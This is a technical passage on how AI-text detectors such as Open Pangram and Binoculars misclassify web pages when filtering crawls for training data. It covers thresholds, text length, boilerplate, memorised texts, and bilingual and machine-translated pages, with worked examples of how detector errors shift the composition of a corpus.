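Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram, and it flagged only about 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT. Sampling explains part of the difference from the 4.5% that Visokay and colleagues found. Visokay and colleagues deliberately drew many pages from the most central domains, which make up about 4% of eligible pages but nearly a fifth of their English-only control pages. Open Pangram's false positive rate is highest in this tier, at 7.9%, compared with 2.7% in the least central tier. Reweighting the six tiers by their actual size lowers the overall rate from 4.5% to roughly 3.2%.

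Pew also included the roughly 42% of captures that Visokay and colleagues excluded as too short. If Open Pangram never flagged such pages, its rate over all captures would be about 1.9%. Even under that generous assumption, the two rates would still differ by a factor of two, which would have to come from the threshold and the text extraction.

The threshold is a likely cause. Pew used 0.2, and a threshold chosen on benchmark text can be even lower if nearly all the human texts in the benchmark score close to 0. Other human text can require a far higher threshold. *IdeaLens* (2026) calibrated the same model on 80,000 human documents and had to set the threshold at 0.828 to get 1% false positives.

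The effect of text extraction is harder to predict. Boilerplate might set off false flags, but Pew, which scored menus along with the main text, had fewer of them, perhaps because menus dilute the score. Extra material around a text does affect some detectors. When Dolezal and colleagues wrapped AI-generated text in HTML, the share that Binoculars flagged fell from 100% to 88.6%, though Pangram v3's scores did not change. Nobody has run both thresholds on both versions of the same pages, which would separate the effect of the threshold from that of text extraction.

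### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs Open Pangram over 1,000 English-only pages and 1,000 bilingual pages from the August 2026 crawl and removes everything it flags. The table uses Visokay and colleagues' prevalence estimates, their control-crawl false positive rates, and the 72% sensitivity they measured on RAID's generated texts. The last column shows the same filter applied to English-only pages from a control crawl.

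| Per 1,000 pages | English-only, 2026 | Bilingual, 2026 | English-only, before 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 328 | 202 | about 0 |
| AI text removed | 236 | 145 | about 0 |
| AI text kept | 92 | 57 | about 0 |
| Human pages removed | 30 | 227 | 45 |
| Human pages kept | 642 | 571 | 955 |
| Human share of removed pages | 11% | 61% | nearly 100% |
| AI share of kept pages | 12.5% | 9% | about 0% |

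The filter works reasonably well on the English-only pages, where it removes eight AI-written pages for every human-written one. Most of the bilingual pages it removes are human-written, as are nearly all the pages it removes from crawls made before 2022. A developer who combines dozens of crawls would therefore do better to leave the old ones unfiltered.

The example is illustrative, because RAID's texts come mostly from older models and no benchmark covers bilingual pages. But the human share of removals doesn't depend much on the exact sensitivity. As sensitivity rises from 66% to 100%, the range Visokay and colleagues found on English benchmarks, that share falls from 12% to 8% on English-only pages and from 63% to 53% on bilingual ones. Pew's figures give a similar result for English. With a 10% flag rate, 1% false positives and the same 72% sensitivity, about 9% of flagged pages would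 be human-written.

A larger doubt is whether benchmark sensitivities carry over to web pages. Binoculars catches 73% of the AI text in RAID. If it did as well on the web and the table above is roughly right, it would flag about half of the English-only and bilingual pages that Open Pangram flags. In the most recent crawls it flags only 8% to 13% of them. Binoculars may miss most edited text and most output from newer models, or more of Open Pangram's flags may be wrong than the control crawls suggest. Visokay and colleagues' model fits the first explanation better, but there are no labelled pages from recent crawls to test it on.

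The errors also change the balance between languages. English-only, bilingual and non-English pages make up 37%, 25% and 38% of the crawl, leaving aside the few whose language is unknown. A perfect filter would raise the bilingual share slightly, to 27%. Open Pangram, at the error rates above, would cut it to 20% by wrongly flagging human-written bilingual pages. It would also raise the non-English share to 45%, against 41% with a perfect filter, partly because it catches only 36% of the AI text in the non-English benchmark and partly because it wrongly flags very few non-English pages. (The English-only and bilingual rates account for all 1,593 flags in the random subsample, so this calculation sets the non-English rate to zero.)

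The same calculation by domain shows a smaller distortion. The false positive rates in this table come from English-only control pages and the prevalence estimates come from pages in all languages, so the results are approximate.

| Domain | False positive rate | Human share of removed pages | Weight relative to .com, perfect filter | Weight relative to .com, Open Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 5.2% | 15% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
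| .net | 3.8% | 17% | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| .org | 4.1% | 25% | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| .edu | 2.2% | 32% | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| .gov | 3.4% | 43% | 1.34 | 1.23 |

The filter removes 5.2% of human-written pages on .com, the largest share among the domains compared, but these pages are a small part of what it removes there because it also removes so much AI text. On .gov it removes little, but over two-fifths of what it removes is human-written. Because the filter misses some AI text, more .com pages stay in the mix, which is the main reason .edu's relative weight rises by a quarter instead of a third.

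Open Pangram's errors cancel most of the shift toward central domains. A perfect filter would raise the weight of the most central domains relative to the least central by 22%. Open Pangram would raise it by only 8%, because its false positives are most common on the most central domains, which have the least AI text. Almost half of the pages it removed from those domains would be human-written.

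A different detector would remove different pages. On the English-only control pages, Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% of .com pages but 4.9% of .edu pages and 4.7% of .gov pages, the reverse of Open Pangram's pattern. It flagged only 2.8% of bilingual pages. Even two detectors from the same company can disagree about many pages. Pew ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96% of them, mostly pages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two detectors flagged about the same number of pages, they agreed on only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

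A developer who could afford Pangram 4 might get an English training mix close to the perfect filter's. At the rates Visokay and colleagues measured, Pangram 4 would remove about 285 of the 328 AI pages in the first column and hardly any of the human pages. None of these teams filtered a training corpus and measured how its composition changed, so all the figures for the resulting mix are calculated from separately measured rates.

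### Trading one error for the other

He, Govindan and colleagues cite benchmark results for Binoculars in which a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate from 5% to 1% but raised the share of AI text Binoculars missed from 20% to 27%. On another benchmark, that share rose from 33% to 42%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common AI text is. In a set of 1,000 English-only pages, 328 of them AI text, the stricter setting keeps 27 more human pages and 23 more AI pages, assuming the first pair of miss rates. If only 5% of the pages are AI text, it keeps 38 more human pages and three or four more AI pages. A single threshold for the whole crawl will therefore be too lenient for recent commercial pages or too harsh for old pages and university sites. A developer could use control crawls to set a separate threshold for each group, though for bilingual pages this might mean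 losing most of the classifier's sensitivity.

Some commercial detectors return labels, so the developer has to choose which ones to act on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used university application essays from before ChatGPT as controls. GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labelled these essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepted less confident verdicts, the false positive rate rose roughly tenfold.

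Requiring two detectors to agree would greatly reduce false positives, but it would also leave most of the recent web pages flagged by Open Pangram in the mix. Open Pangram and Binoculars make almost unrelated mistakes on human text. Of 1.77 million control pages containing English, both flagged 5,278, or 0.3%, about as many as chance would predict. On RAID, both flagged 58% of the AI texts, which would be a modest loss of sensitivity. On recent web pages, however, Binoculars also flags only about a tenth of the pages that Open Pangram flags, so the joint rule would keep the other nine-tenths.

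Judging whole sites instead of single pages can reduce both errors. He, Govindan and colleagues collect the Binoculars scores of 15 pages from a site and pass a summary of them to a second, very simple classifier. With one page per site, that classifier wrongly flagged 0.70% of human sites and missed 15.2% of AI-dominated ones. With 15 pages, the rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. Cleaning the pages first mattered about as much. Without the filters for length, prose quality and duplication, the rates were 1.7% and 13.7%. The human sites in this test date from 2014, and the researchers made the AI sites themselves by replacing the main text of real pages. Only a third of the sites in their recent sample had 15 usable pages, so a developer would need another rule for the rest. A site-level filter also removes human writing on mostly AI sites and keeps AI pages on mostly human ones.

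### Removing pages or reducing their weight

Instead of removing flagged pages, a developer could give them a fixed lower weight, which acts as a weaker filter. In the English-only example, halving their weight would lose the equivalent of 15 human pages instead of 30. But the AI share of the mix would fall only from 33% to 24%, compared with 12.5% under removal.

Weighting is more useful if the weight reflects the probability that a person wrote the page. In the worked example, that probability is 11% for a flagged English-only page, 61% for a flagged bilingual page and nearly 100% for a page from a control crawl, even if all three have the same detector score. With these weights, the 1,000 bilingual pages would lose the equivalent of 89 human pages, down from 227. But the AI share of that group would fall only from 20% to 17%, because a flag from Open Pangram is weak evidence that a bilingual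 page is AI-written.

Using Open Pangram's raw score as the discount would have a different effect, since the score represents the degree of AI editing. A lightly edited human draft would keep most of its weight, and a fully generated page would keep almost none. A developer may want that, but a human page that wrongly scores close to 1 would still lose almost all its weight. Drayson and colleagues tested a related approach, resampling documents by detector score, in an experiment on model collapse.

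Weighting also limits the damage when mistakes cluster. If a site's template sets off the detector on every page, hard removal deletes the whole site, including any facts or vocabulary that occur nowhere else. Even a small weight keeps some of its pages in the training data.

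## Boilerplate, memorised passages and short pages

A detector can flag a human-written page because much of its text is boilerplate, because the scoring model has memorised the text, or because the page has too few words to score reliably. These causes often occur together, as on a shop page with two lines of description above a long disclaimer, but they need different remedies. Cleaner text extraction and a minimum length, for example, don't prevent a detector from flagging a long memorised text such as scripture or a statute.

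### Template text

A returns policy or an investor disclaimer is mostly stock phrases that appear in thousands of versions in language models' training data, so a model can easily predict each next word. The same text also repeats across a site's pages. If the extractor leaves a shop's disclaimer in place, a detector that reacts to it will make the same mistake across the whole site.

This would explain why Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's false positives cluster within domains, though another possible reason is that pages on one site often share an author and a house style. A false positive rate of 4.5% could mean that every site loses about one page in 22, or that one site in 22 loses all its pages. Clustering brings the result closer to the second case.

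### Memorised passages

A language model trained on many copies of a text can predict its words almost exactly, and a perplexity detector built on that model may misclassify the text as AI-generated. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it labelled three as AI-generated because they scored below its threshold of 0.901.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Baseline | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
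| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Yes |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Passage from the series *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | No |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | No |
| "To Fall in Love with You", an unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | No |

The Constitution scores almost as low as GPT-4's capybara paragraph. Dividing by the baseline gives memorised text some protection, because the baseline also falls when both models are confident about what comes next. "Blowin' in the Wind", for example, has less than half the log-perplexity of the Dickens chapter and still passes. But the Constitution's wording is more predictable than even its lowered baseline implies, so its score stays well under the threshold.

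Eleven hand-picked texts can show that the error happens, but not how often. Fame alone doesn't cause it, since the Dickens chapter passes easily. On the web, He and Govindan's Binoculars-based system flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. They write that detectors in general are prone to this mistake, though the scores above are for Binoculars alone.

Hans and colleagues point out that flagging memorised text may be acceptable in a plagiarism check but undesirable when removing AI text from a training corpus. The error is also systematic. A detector that has memorised a statute should give every clean copy about the same low score, so a filter that removes one copy would probably remove them all rather than missing some by chance. Deduplication may already have left only one copy, which the filter could then remove.

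### Too few words to average

Binoculars divides one per-token average by another, and averages over few tokens are noisy. If the surprise of each token has a standard deviation of σ and the tokens are independent, the average over *L* tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√*L*. A passage of 100 tokens then has twice the noise of one with 400. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, which makes the noise larger at every length, but it still falls roughly as 1/√*L*.

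Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a fixed threshold. Suppose a threshold gives a chosen false positive rate at *n*<sub>0</sub> tokens and lies *z* standard deviations from the average human score. At *n* tokens,

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*<sub>0</sub>))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. For a 1% rate at 200 tokens, *z* is 2.33. At 50 tokens the noise is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations away, and the false positive rate rises to 12.2%.

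The test of the formula used passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, along with AI text from two open models. The thresholds were set for a target false-positive rate of 5% at 200 tokens. The last column of the table shows how much AI text Binoculars catches when each length has its own threshold, which keeps the false-positive rate near 5%.

| Tokens | False positives, formula | False positives, Binoculars | False positives, plain log-likelihood | Sensitivity of Binoculars, threshold reset |
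|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59% |
| 100 | 12% | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 50 | 21% | 16.7% | 3.5% | 22% |
| 20 | 30% | 24.0% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 36% | 29.4% | 1.0% | 11% |

Binoculars follows the formula loosely, but a simpler detector that uses only the average log-probability of the words is less likely to flag short human passages than long ones. The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length, which is true of Binoculars but not of average log-probability. All text is harder to predict with little context, so short human passages look more human to the simpler detector. A developer therefore can't assume that every detector over-flags short pages, although all of them lose sensitivity on those pages.

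Control crawls confirm the pattern for Binoculars on real pages, and show a different one for Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues give these false positive rates for English-only pages from before 2022:

| Characters of main text | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 500–900 | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The decline for Binoculars is somewhat slower than noise alone would produce. If pages in the first two rows are typically 700 and 1,300 characters long, the formula predicts a fall from 6.9% to about 2%, but the observed fall is to 3.4%. Longer pages may also differ from short ones in subject and style. The square-root argument doesn't explain why Open Pangram, a trained classifier that doesn't average token probabilities, makes most of its errors on the longest pages.

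Short texts are also hard to classify in other benchmarks. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on only the opening tokens of each document and found that it detects more AI text as length grows. He and Govindan report that Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts at 256 tokens and 20% at 128 on one dataset. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that the detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it passed. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words.

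A benchmark with longer texts can hide this problem. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) set one threshold per detector to give a 5% false positive rate across all its human texts, which averaged 378 tokens. The rate for 80-word pages could be very different.

### DeGenTWeb's test on whole sites

He and Govindan measured how much cleaning pages and pooling their scores can reduce these errors. Their human examples are 10,000 sites from Common Crawl's October 2014 archive. They made the AI examples from 1,172 of the same sites. A model described each page in 50 to 100 words and then, in a fresh session with only that description, wrote a new main text. They kept the original menus, sidebars and footers so that a classifier couldn't use the boilerplate to tell the two versions apart. They rotated among eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

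The DeGenTWeb system extracts the main text of each page with Trafilatura and applies the same length, prose and duplicate filters as the team's survey of Common Crawl. The length filter requires at least 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and the prose filter uses a relaxed version of Dolma's rules. The duplicate filter discards any page that shares more than half its content with other pages on the same site.

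A linear classifier pools the Binoculars scores of 15 pages by weighting every tenth percentile of the scores, from the 10th to the 90th. He and Govindan trained this classifier on half the sites and tested it on the other half, in 30 random splits. They report the 90th percentile of each error rate across the splits, which makes the figures slightly pessimistic.

| Pages allowed | Human sites wrongly flagged | AI-dominated sites missed |
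|---|---|---|
| Any with English text | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| At least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Also passing the prose rules | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Also at most half duplicated | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The length filter halves both errors, and the prose rules then cut each by about three-quarters. The duplicate filter nearly halves the remaining false positives without catching more AI text, which fits the idea that repeated template text triggers false flags. But the numbers for this last step are small, with wrongly flagged sites falling from about 11 to six in a test half of 5,000 human sites.

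When the researchers inspected the 20 human sites that the system had flagged, they found that the main causes were memorised text, as on htmlbible.com, and boilerplate that had survived extraction, such as the disclaimer footers on shopping1.hp.com. Both kinds of error repeat from page to page, so pooling can't average them away.

Pooling works best when the errors differ from page to page. Both error rates fell steeply up to five pages per site and levelled off by 15. A single threshold on the Binoculars score classified 87% of pages on AI-dominated sites correctly. By a rough calculation, a majority vote over 15 pages would miss about 0.02% of those sites if the mistakes were independent. The actual system, which doesn't use a simple majority vote, missed 1.5%. A difference that large still suggests that Binoculars is more likely to miss a page on a site where it has missed others.

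DeGenTWeb also did well on sites unlike its training examples. It missed about one site from each of two AI website builders, out of 45 made with Wix and 39 made with B12. The team made another 328 sites by asking a model to polish human-written pages, and the system labelled all but one to three of them human-written, as intended. A developer who also wants to remove AI-revised text would count nearly all of those sites as misses.

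### Why Binoculars looks useless on single crawl pages

The Youden index is a detector's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. (This is equivalent to the usual definition, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, because specificity is the share of human pages that pass.) A perfect detector has an index of 1, and a detector that flags AI and human pages at the same rate has an index of 0. DeGenTWeb's index is 0.98 at the error rates above.

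Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars page by page on crawl text. They used their model to estimate its index, which ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 depending on the kind of page, with a weighted average of 0.01. On this estimate, removing the pages that Binoculars flagged would be about as effective as removing pages at random.

Pooling can't explain most of the difference, since DeGenTWeb still has an index of 0.84 with a single page per site. The prose and duplicate filters can't explain most of it on their own either, because the system reaches about 0.85 when it pools 15 pages and filters only for English text. He and Govindan don't report a run with one page and no filters, which would be closest to what Visokay and colleagues did.

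The two figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. He and Govindan knew which pages were AI text because they had made those pages themselves. Visokay and colleagues had no labelled AI pages from the crawl, so they used a model to estimate sensitivity from benchmarks and from how often Binoculars and Open Pangram flag the same pages.

The near-zero index describes the model's settings for the control crawls and may partly be an artefact. The model attributes some of Open Pangram's flags in those crawls to real AI text. Binoculars flags the pages behind those flags about as rarely as any others, so the model gives Binoculars a sensitivity of only 4.6%. However, Pangram 4 confirmed none of Open Pangram's flags in the subsample it checked. If those flags are mistakes, Binoculars correctly left those pages unflagged.

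The model allows sensitivity to change after 2021, and the estimated shift for Binoculars raises its sensitivity from 4.6% to about 18%. Subtracting a false positive rate of around 3% gives an index of roughly 0.15 on recent crawls, which is better than chance but far below its index of about 0.7 on RAID.

He and Govindan have separate evidence that Binoculars detects real changes in web pages. They compared pages dated before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14% of the sites, at least three-quarters of the later pages scored lower than three-quarters of the earlier ones. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1% of sites showed such a drop. Site redesigns could account for some of the drops, but an uninformative detector would be unlikely to produce so many.

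The rest of the gap probably comes from the AI text itself. DeGenTWeb's examples are fully generated, mostly by models whose output Binoculars detects well, while the crawls also contain edited text and output from newer models. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, DeGenTWeb missed all 67 new test sites. The available data aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributes, or how many of Open Pangram's recent flags are wrong.

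### What a corpus loses and keeps

For most kinds of text, the evidence is either single cases or inferences from how the filters work. Studies report rates by text length and domain type, but not for genres such as statutes or recipes.

| Kind of text | Why it may disappear | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short pages of prose | Noisy scores | Measured on control crawls: Binoculars flags 6.9% of human pages with 500–900 characters |
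| Scripture | Memorised | One flagged site |
| Constitutions and famous speeches | Memorised | Two flagged texts |
| Other laws and software licences | Stock phrasing, many copies | Inferred |
| Product pages | Disclaimers left in the text | One flagged shop |
| Forms, price lists and specifications | Prose rules discard them before scoring | Inferred from the rules |
| Separate comments, reviews and short answers | Below the minimum length | Follows from the length rule |

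Binoculars flags human pages on .gov sites at a higher rate, which would fit the idea that it removes laws and official forms. This remains a guess, because Visokay and colleagues don't separate laws and forms from other .gov pages, such as press releases or park opening times.

Losing the text of a law or scripture from the web portion of a corpus may matter less than it seems, since a developer can add a clean copy from another source. Product pages and short answers are harder to replace because each contains facts that may appear nowhere else.

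A Binoculars filter also keeps text that a developer might not want. Hans and colleagues scored random sequences of tokens and got an average of about 1.35, well above the average of around 1 for human writing. Garbled text and strings of code numbers therefore score as very human, and other filters have to remove them.

### Remedies and what they exclude

Better extraction is the most direct way to deal with template text. It can still remove too much, because any rule that recognises boilerplate also catches human text with the same form. For example, a rule that drops lines without final punctuation removes menus, but also table entries and many lines of verse. He and Govindan used this rule to clean pages but not to reject them, because the original version in Dolma threw out many valid texts by rejecting any page that lost more than half its lines. Their duplicate filter would also exclude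 local branch pages that differ only in opening hours and directions.

A minimum length removes the noisiest scores but leaves much text unscored. In He and Govindan's samples, the 200-token minimum excluded most of the English pages from Common Crawl and about 41% of those from Bing search results. Visokay and colleagues note that a thread of short comments can still meet a minimum length as a single page, so one score covers many authors.

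A developer could keep pages that are too short to score. If it kept every page under 150 words, the detector would remove no human pages of that length. Visokay and colleagues estimate that these pages make up 21% of eligible pages and that 15% of them contain AI text. Exempting them would let through about 14% of all the AI pages in the crawl, even if the detector caught all the others.

Setting a separate threshold for each length is a compromise. It let Janga and Zhan keep false positives at about 5% from 10 to 200 tokens, but at 10 tokens Binoculars then missed nearly 90% of AI text. The length bands have to be narrow, because one threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens gave Binoculars false positive rates between 10.6% and 1.4%. Janga and Zhan also propose that detectors return no verdict at lengths where they catch too little AI text. Only Binoculars at 200 tokens reached a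 sensitivity of 50%, and none reached 80%. By their formula, the length a detector needs rises with the inverse square of the gap between its average human and AI scores. Halving the gap quadruples the length, so some detectors need very long texts. They estimate that plain log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text at 5% false positives.

Adjusting for length doesn't correct for differences between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, a log-likelihood threshold with a false positive rate of about 5% overall had a rate of 13.2% on Wikipedia passages and 0.8% on news.

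Site-level decisions have the lowest measured error rates but apply to few sites. He and Govindan started with 1,297,346 sites and could classify only 117,069 (9%), because the rest had too few usable pages. AI text is also most common on small sites. Visokay and colleagues found medians of only 9 to 28 pages per domain in the two least central tiers of the web, which hold 99% of domains. Those counts were taken before any filter for prose or duplicates, so many of these sites would fall short of 15 usable pages.

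A site-level filter also discards human-written pages from sites that later switched to AI text. Among the sites from search results that DeGenTWeb classed as mostly AI text, 883 had at least three archived pages from before ChatGPT's release and three from after it. When He and Govindan applied an ordinary page threshold to these pages, Binoculars flagged 65.3% of the later ones but only 5.4% of the 7,998 earlier ones. Excluding these sites from every crawl would therefore discard more than 7,500 earlier pages that Binoculars did not flag. A developer could avoid most of that loss by excluding only pages first captured after the switch.

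## Non-English, bilingual and translated pages

A detector trained on English may miss nearly all the AI text in other languages because the patterns it learned don't occur there. It may instead flag human text in those languages because it looks unlike the human writing it trained on.

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, found both failures in Kazakh when testing five public English-trained detectors from Hugging Face at their default thresholds. The human passages came from encyclopedia, news, educational and other web pages that predate ChatGPT. Four language models wrote the AI passages.

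| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR RoBERTa | 81.4% | 52.2% | 0.292 |
| Desklib DeBERTa | 59.3% | 68.6% | 0.537 |
| Fakespot RoBERTa | 25.5% | 35.2% | 0.621 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 11.8% | 19.6% | 0.650 |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.499 |

TMR flags human writing more often than AI text, and HC3 flags nothing. Ozaman then reset each threshold to give 1% false positives on a separate set of Kazakh human passages. None of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI text, and four flagged human test passages more often than that. The study did not test commercial detectors.

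### Sensitivity on the multilingual benchmark

To correct their estimates for non-English pages, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on a benchmark that includes 2,782 AI texts in eight languages other than English. The last column of the table applies each sensitivity to 1,000 non-English pages from August 2026, assuming no false positives. They estimate that about 170 of those pages would contain AI text.

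| Detector | Non-English sensitivity | AI share of kept pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 (commercial) | 0.708 | 5.6% |
| Open Pangram | 0.363 | 11.5% |
| Binoculars with Qwen | 0.276 | 12.9% |
| Binoculars with Falcon | 0.151 | 14.8% |
| RoBERTa classifier from EditLens | 0.005 | 16.9% |

Pangram 4's result shows that much of the AI text the other detectors missed is detectable. But filtering with free detectors would lower the AI share of these pages only from 17% to about 11.5%.

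The benchmark comes from a competition that Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025) describe in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*. Besides English, the part that Visokay and colleagues used covers Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian and Urdu, with no human-written Italian. Open Pangram's figure of 36% is an average over these eight languages and may be far off for any one of them. The benchmark's AI texts come from models of around 2023. The part used has no French, Spanish, Japanese or Dutch, and 55.5% of the non-English pages in the team's sample are in languages that none of their validation sets include.

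The competition's final test set was broader, covering 15 languages including Spanish, Japanese and Dutch. Wang and colleagues' baseline detector, trained on multilingual data, was 95.2% accurate on texts from the same sources as its training data but 74.7% accurate on that test set. The best team reached 79.6%. The test set also introduced new subjects and newer models, so unfamiliar languages explain only part of the drop.

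Visokay and colleagues plot false positive rates for non-English text without giving the numbers, but their other results imply that Open Pangram's rate on non-English web pages is close to zero. Its Youden index (sensitivity minus false positive rate) on these pages is 0.37, about the same as its sensitivity. The team used a separate threshold for these pages, set to give 1% false positives on non-English human text. This strict threshold partly explains Open Pangram's low sensitivity.

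Open Pangram's sensitivity on recent non-English pages is less certain. The team's model estimates that it rose from 36% to about 55% after 2021. Only one detector scored these pages, so the data can't distinguish higher sensitivity from more AI text on the web. The estimated AI share of non-English pages ranges from 13% to 22%, depending on how much sensitivity is allowed to shift in the model.

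### Why English cues don't carry over

Part of the problem for perplexity detectors may be the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly on English keeps most English words whole but breaks a Greek or Kazakh word into many fragments. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which presents a rival detector, cites this fragmentation as the cause of the poor results of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on non-Latin scripts and on Czech and Polish. The fragments make the models' probability estimates less stable.

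The Kazakh results suggest that the scoring model's knowledge of the language also matters. Ozaman compared two versions of mGPT that share a tokenizer, one with extra training on Kazakh. The extra training raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.808 to 0.849. The choice of model made a much larger difference to Binoculars, whose AUROC was 0.509, close to guessing, with a pair of Qwen models and 0.931 with a pair of Google's Gemma 4 models. Gemma is related to the Gemini models that wrote most of the AI passages, which may have helped. Even with the Gemma pair, Binoculars caught only half of the AI text at a threshold set for 1% false positives.

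A supervised classifier can also learn the words that language models overuse, and these differ from one language to the next. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its continuations with the real second halves. Each word's score is the logarithm of how much more often it appears in the model's continuations:

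score = ln((AI count + ½) / (human count + ½))

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the ratio finite when a word never occurs in the human text. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 AI continuations and 16 human ones, which gives a score of ln(5,180.5 / 16.5) = 5.75.

The overused words often have the same meaning across languages. Verbs for emphasising or highlighting, such as German *betonen* and Polish *podkreślać*, rank high in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns for importance rank high in 20. Each language needs its own word list, but a classifier built on a multilingual model might apply some of what it learned in English to other languages, because such models represent related meanings in similar ways.

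Word lists also depend on the model that produced the text. In English, GPT's ranking of overused words correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's. Juzek counted each language's 20 most overused words in real news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Their use rose in 26 languages (by 71% in German) but fell in eight, including Persian and Japanese. Changes in which outlets the archive covers could explain some of the falls, but a rise in such words would still be a poor guide to AI use in those eight languages.

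### Bilingual pages

Common Crawl tags each page with the languages it detects, and Visokay and colleagues call a page bilingual if the tags include English and at least one other language. They warn that the tags can reflect the language of menus and footers, so a page counted as bilingual may be a Danish article under an English menu. They applied their English thresholds to these pages.

Open Pangram wrongly flags 28.5% of bilingual control pages. The cause is probably how it handles these pages, since Binoculars flags them no more often than English-only ones. The paper suggests that site templates may be responsible because the flags cluster within domains. English-only pages also have templates, and Open Pangram flags those pages about one-sixth as often, so templates could explain the gap only if the ones on bilingual sites were much more likely to set off the detector.

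The threshold may also be a cause, though the authors do not test this. Open Pangram may give higher scores to human text in other languages than to human text in English. The separate non-English threshold would correct for that difference on pages with no English, but a Danish article with an English menu is judged by the English threshold. Applying the non-English threshold to the bilingual control pages would test this explanation. If it is right, a developer could avoid many of the mistakes by choosing the threshold based on the language of the main text.

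### Machine-translated pages

A chatbot's translation of a human-written page counts as AI text. The output of a dedicated translation system is a borderline case, and the web already had a lot of it before ChatGPT.

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020 in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another and obtained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Of these, 57.1% were in groups that spanned at least three languages. This percentage covers only sentences that had a translation in the data, which were 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones.

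Translations made up a large share of all the text in smaller languages, and machines probably produced most of them. In the ten languages with the least data, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Sentences translated into more languages had lower estimated translation quality, as one would expect if machines produced the mass translations. Much of the mass-translated text that Thompson and colleagues traced came from low-quality English articles, probably written to earn advertising money.

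No later study appears to have repeated this measurement for the whole web, but newer studies have checked single languages. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. At least 29.8% of the documents in that part appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were Hebrew that the language identifier had mislabeled as Yiddish. mC4 predates ChatGPT, so these figures describe older pages.

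Ozaman provides the most direct evidence on whether detectors mistake translated human text for AI text. Language models and a dedicated translation system translated Russian web pages from before 2022 into Kazakh. At thresholds set for 1% false positives on human Kazakh text, four detectors flagged between 0.3% and 17.0% of the translations.

| Detector | Translations flagged |
|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT with Kazakh-trained mGPT | 0.3% |
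| mDeBERTa, trained on Kazakh examples | 7.9% |
| Binoculars with Gemma | 8.2% |
| XLM-R, trained on Kazakh examples | 17.0% |

Three of the four detectors therefore flag translations several times as often as ordinary human text, but all four leave most translations unflagged. Open Pangram probably leaves most older machine translation unflagged too, since control crawls must contain plenty of it and Open Pangram flags almost no non-English control pages.

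Translated text and AI text seem to share some features. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained to recognise translations labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts as translated. A native speaker labelled none of a small sample of these texts as translated, so the classifier was either detecting patterns too subtle for a reader to notice or making mistakes.

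Removing translations doesn't necessarily improve a dataset. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier experiments in Arabic and Indic languages in which models pretrained on machine-translated text performed about as well as models pretrained on native text. But researchers in such experiments choose what to translate, and mass-translated web pages are often low quality even before translation. To remove only those pages, a developer could look for text that exists in many languages, as Thompson and colleagues suggest, which doesn't require an AI-text classifier.

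### Effects on a multilingual mix

A filter can work well in English and still leave most of the AI text in other languages. At the benchmark sensitivities, Open Pangram would leave an AI share of about 12% in both English-only and non-English pages, but only because the non-English pages started with less AI text.

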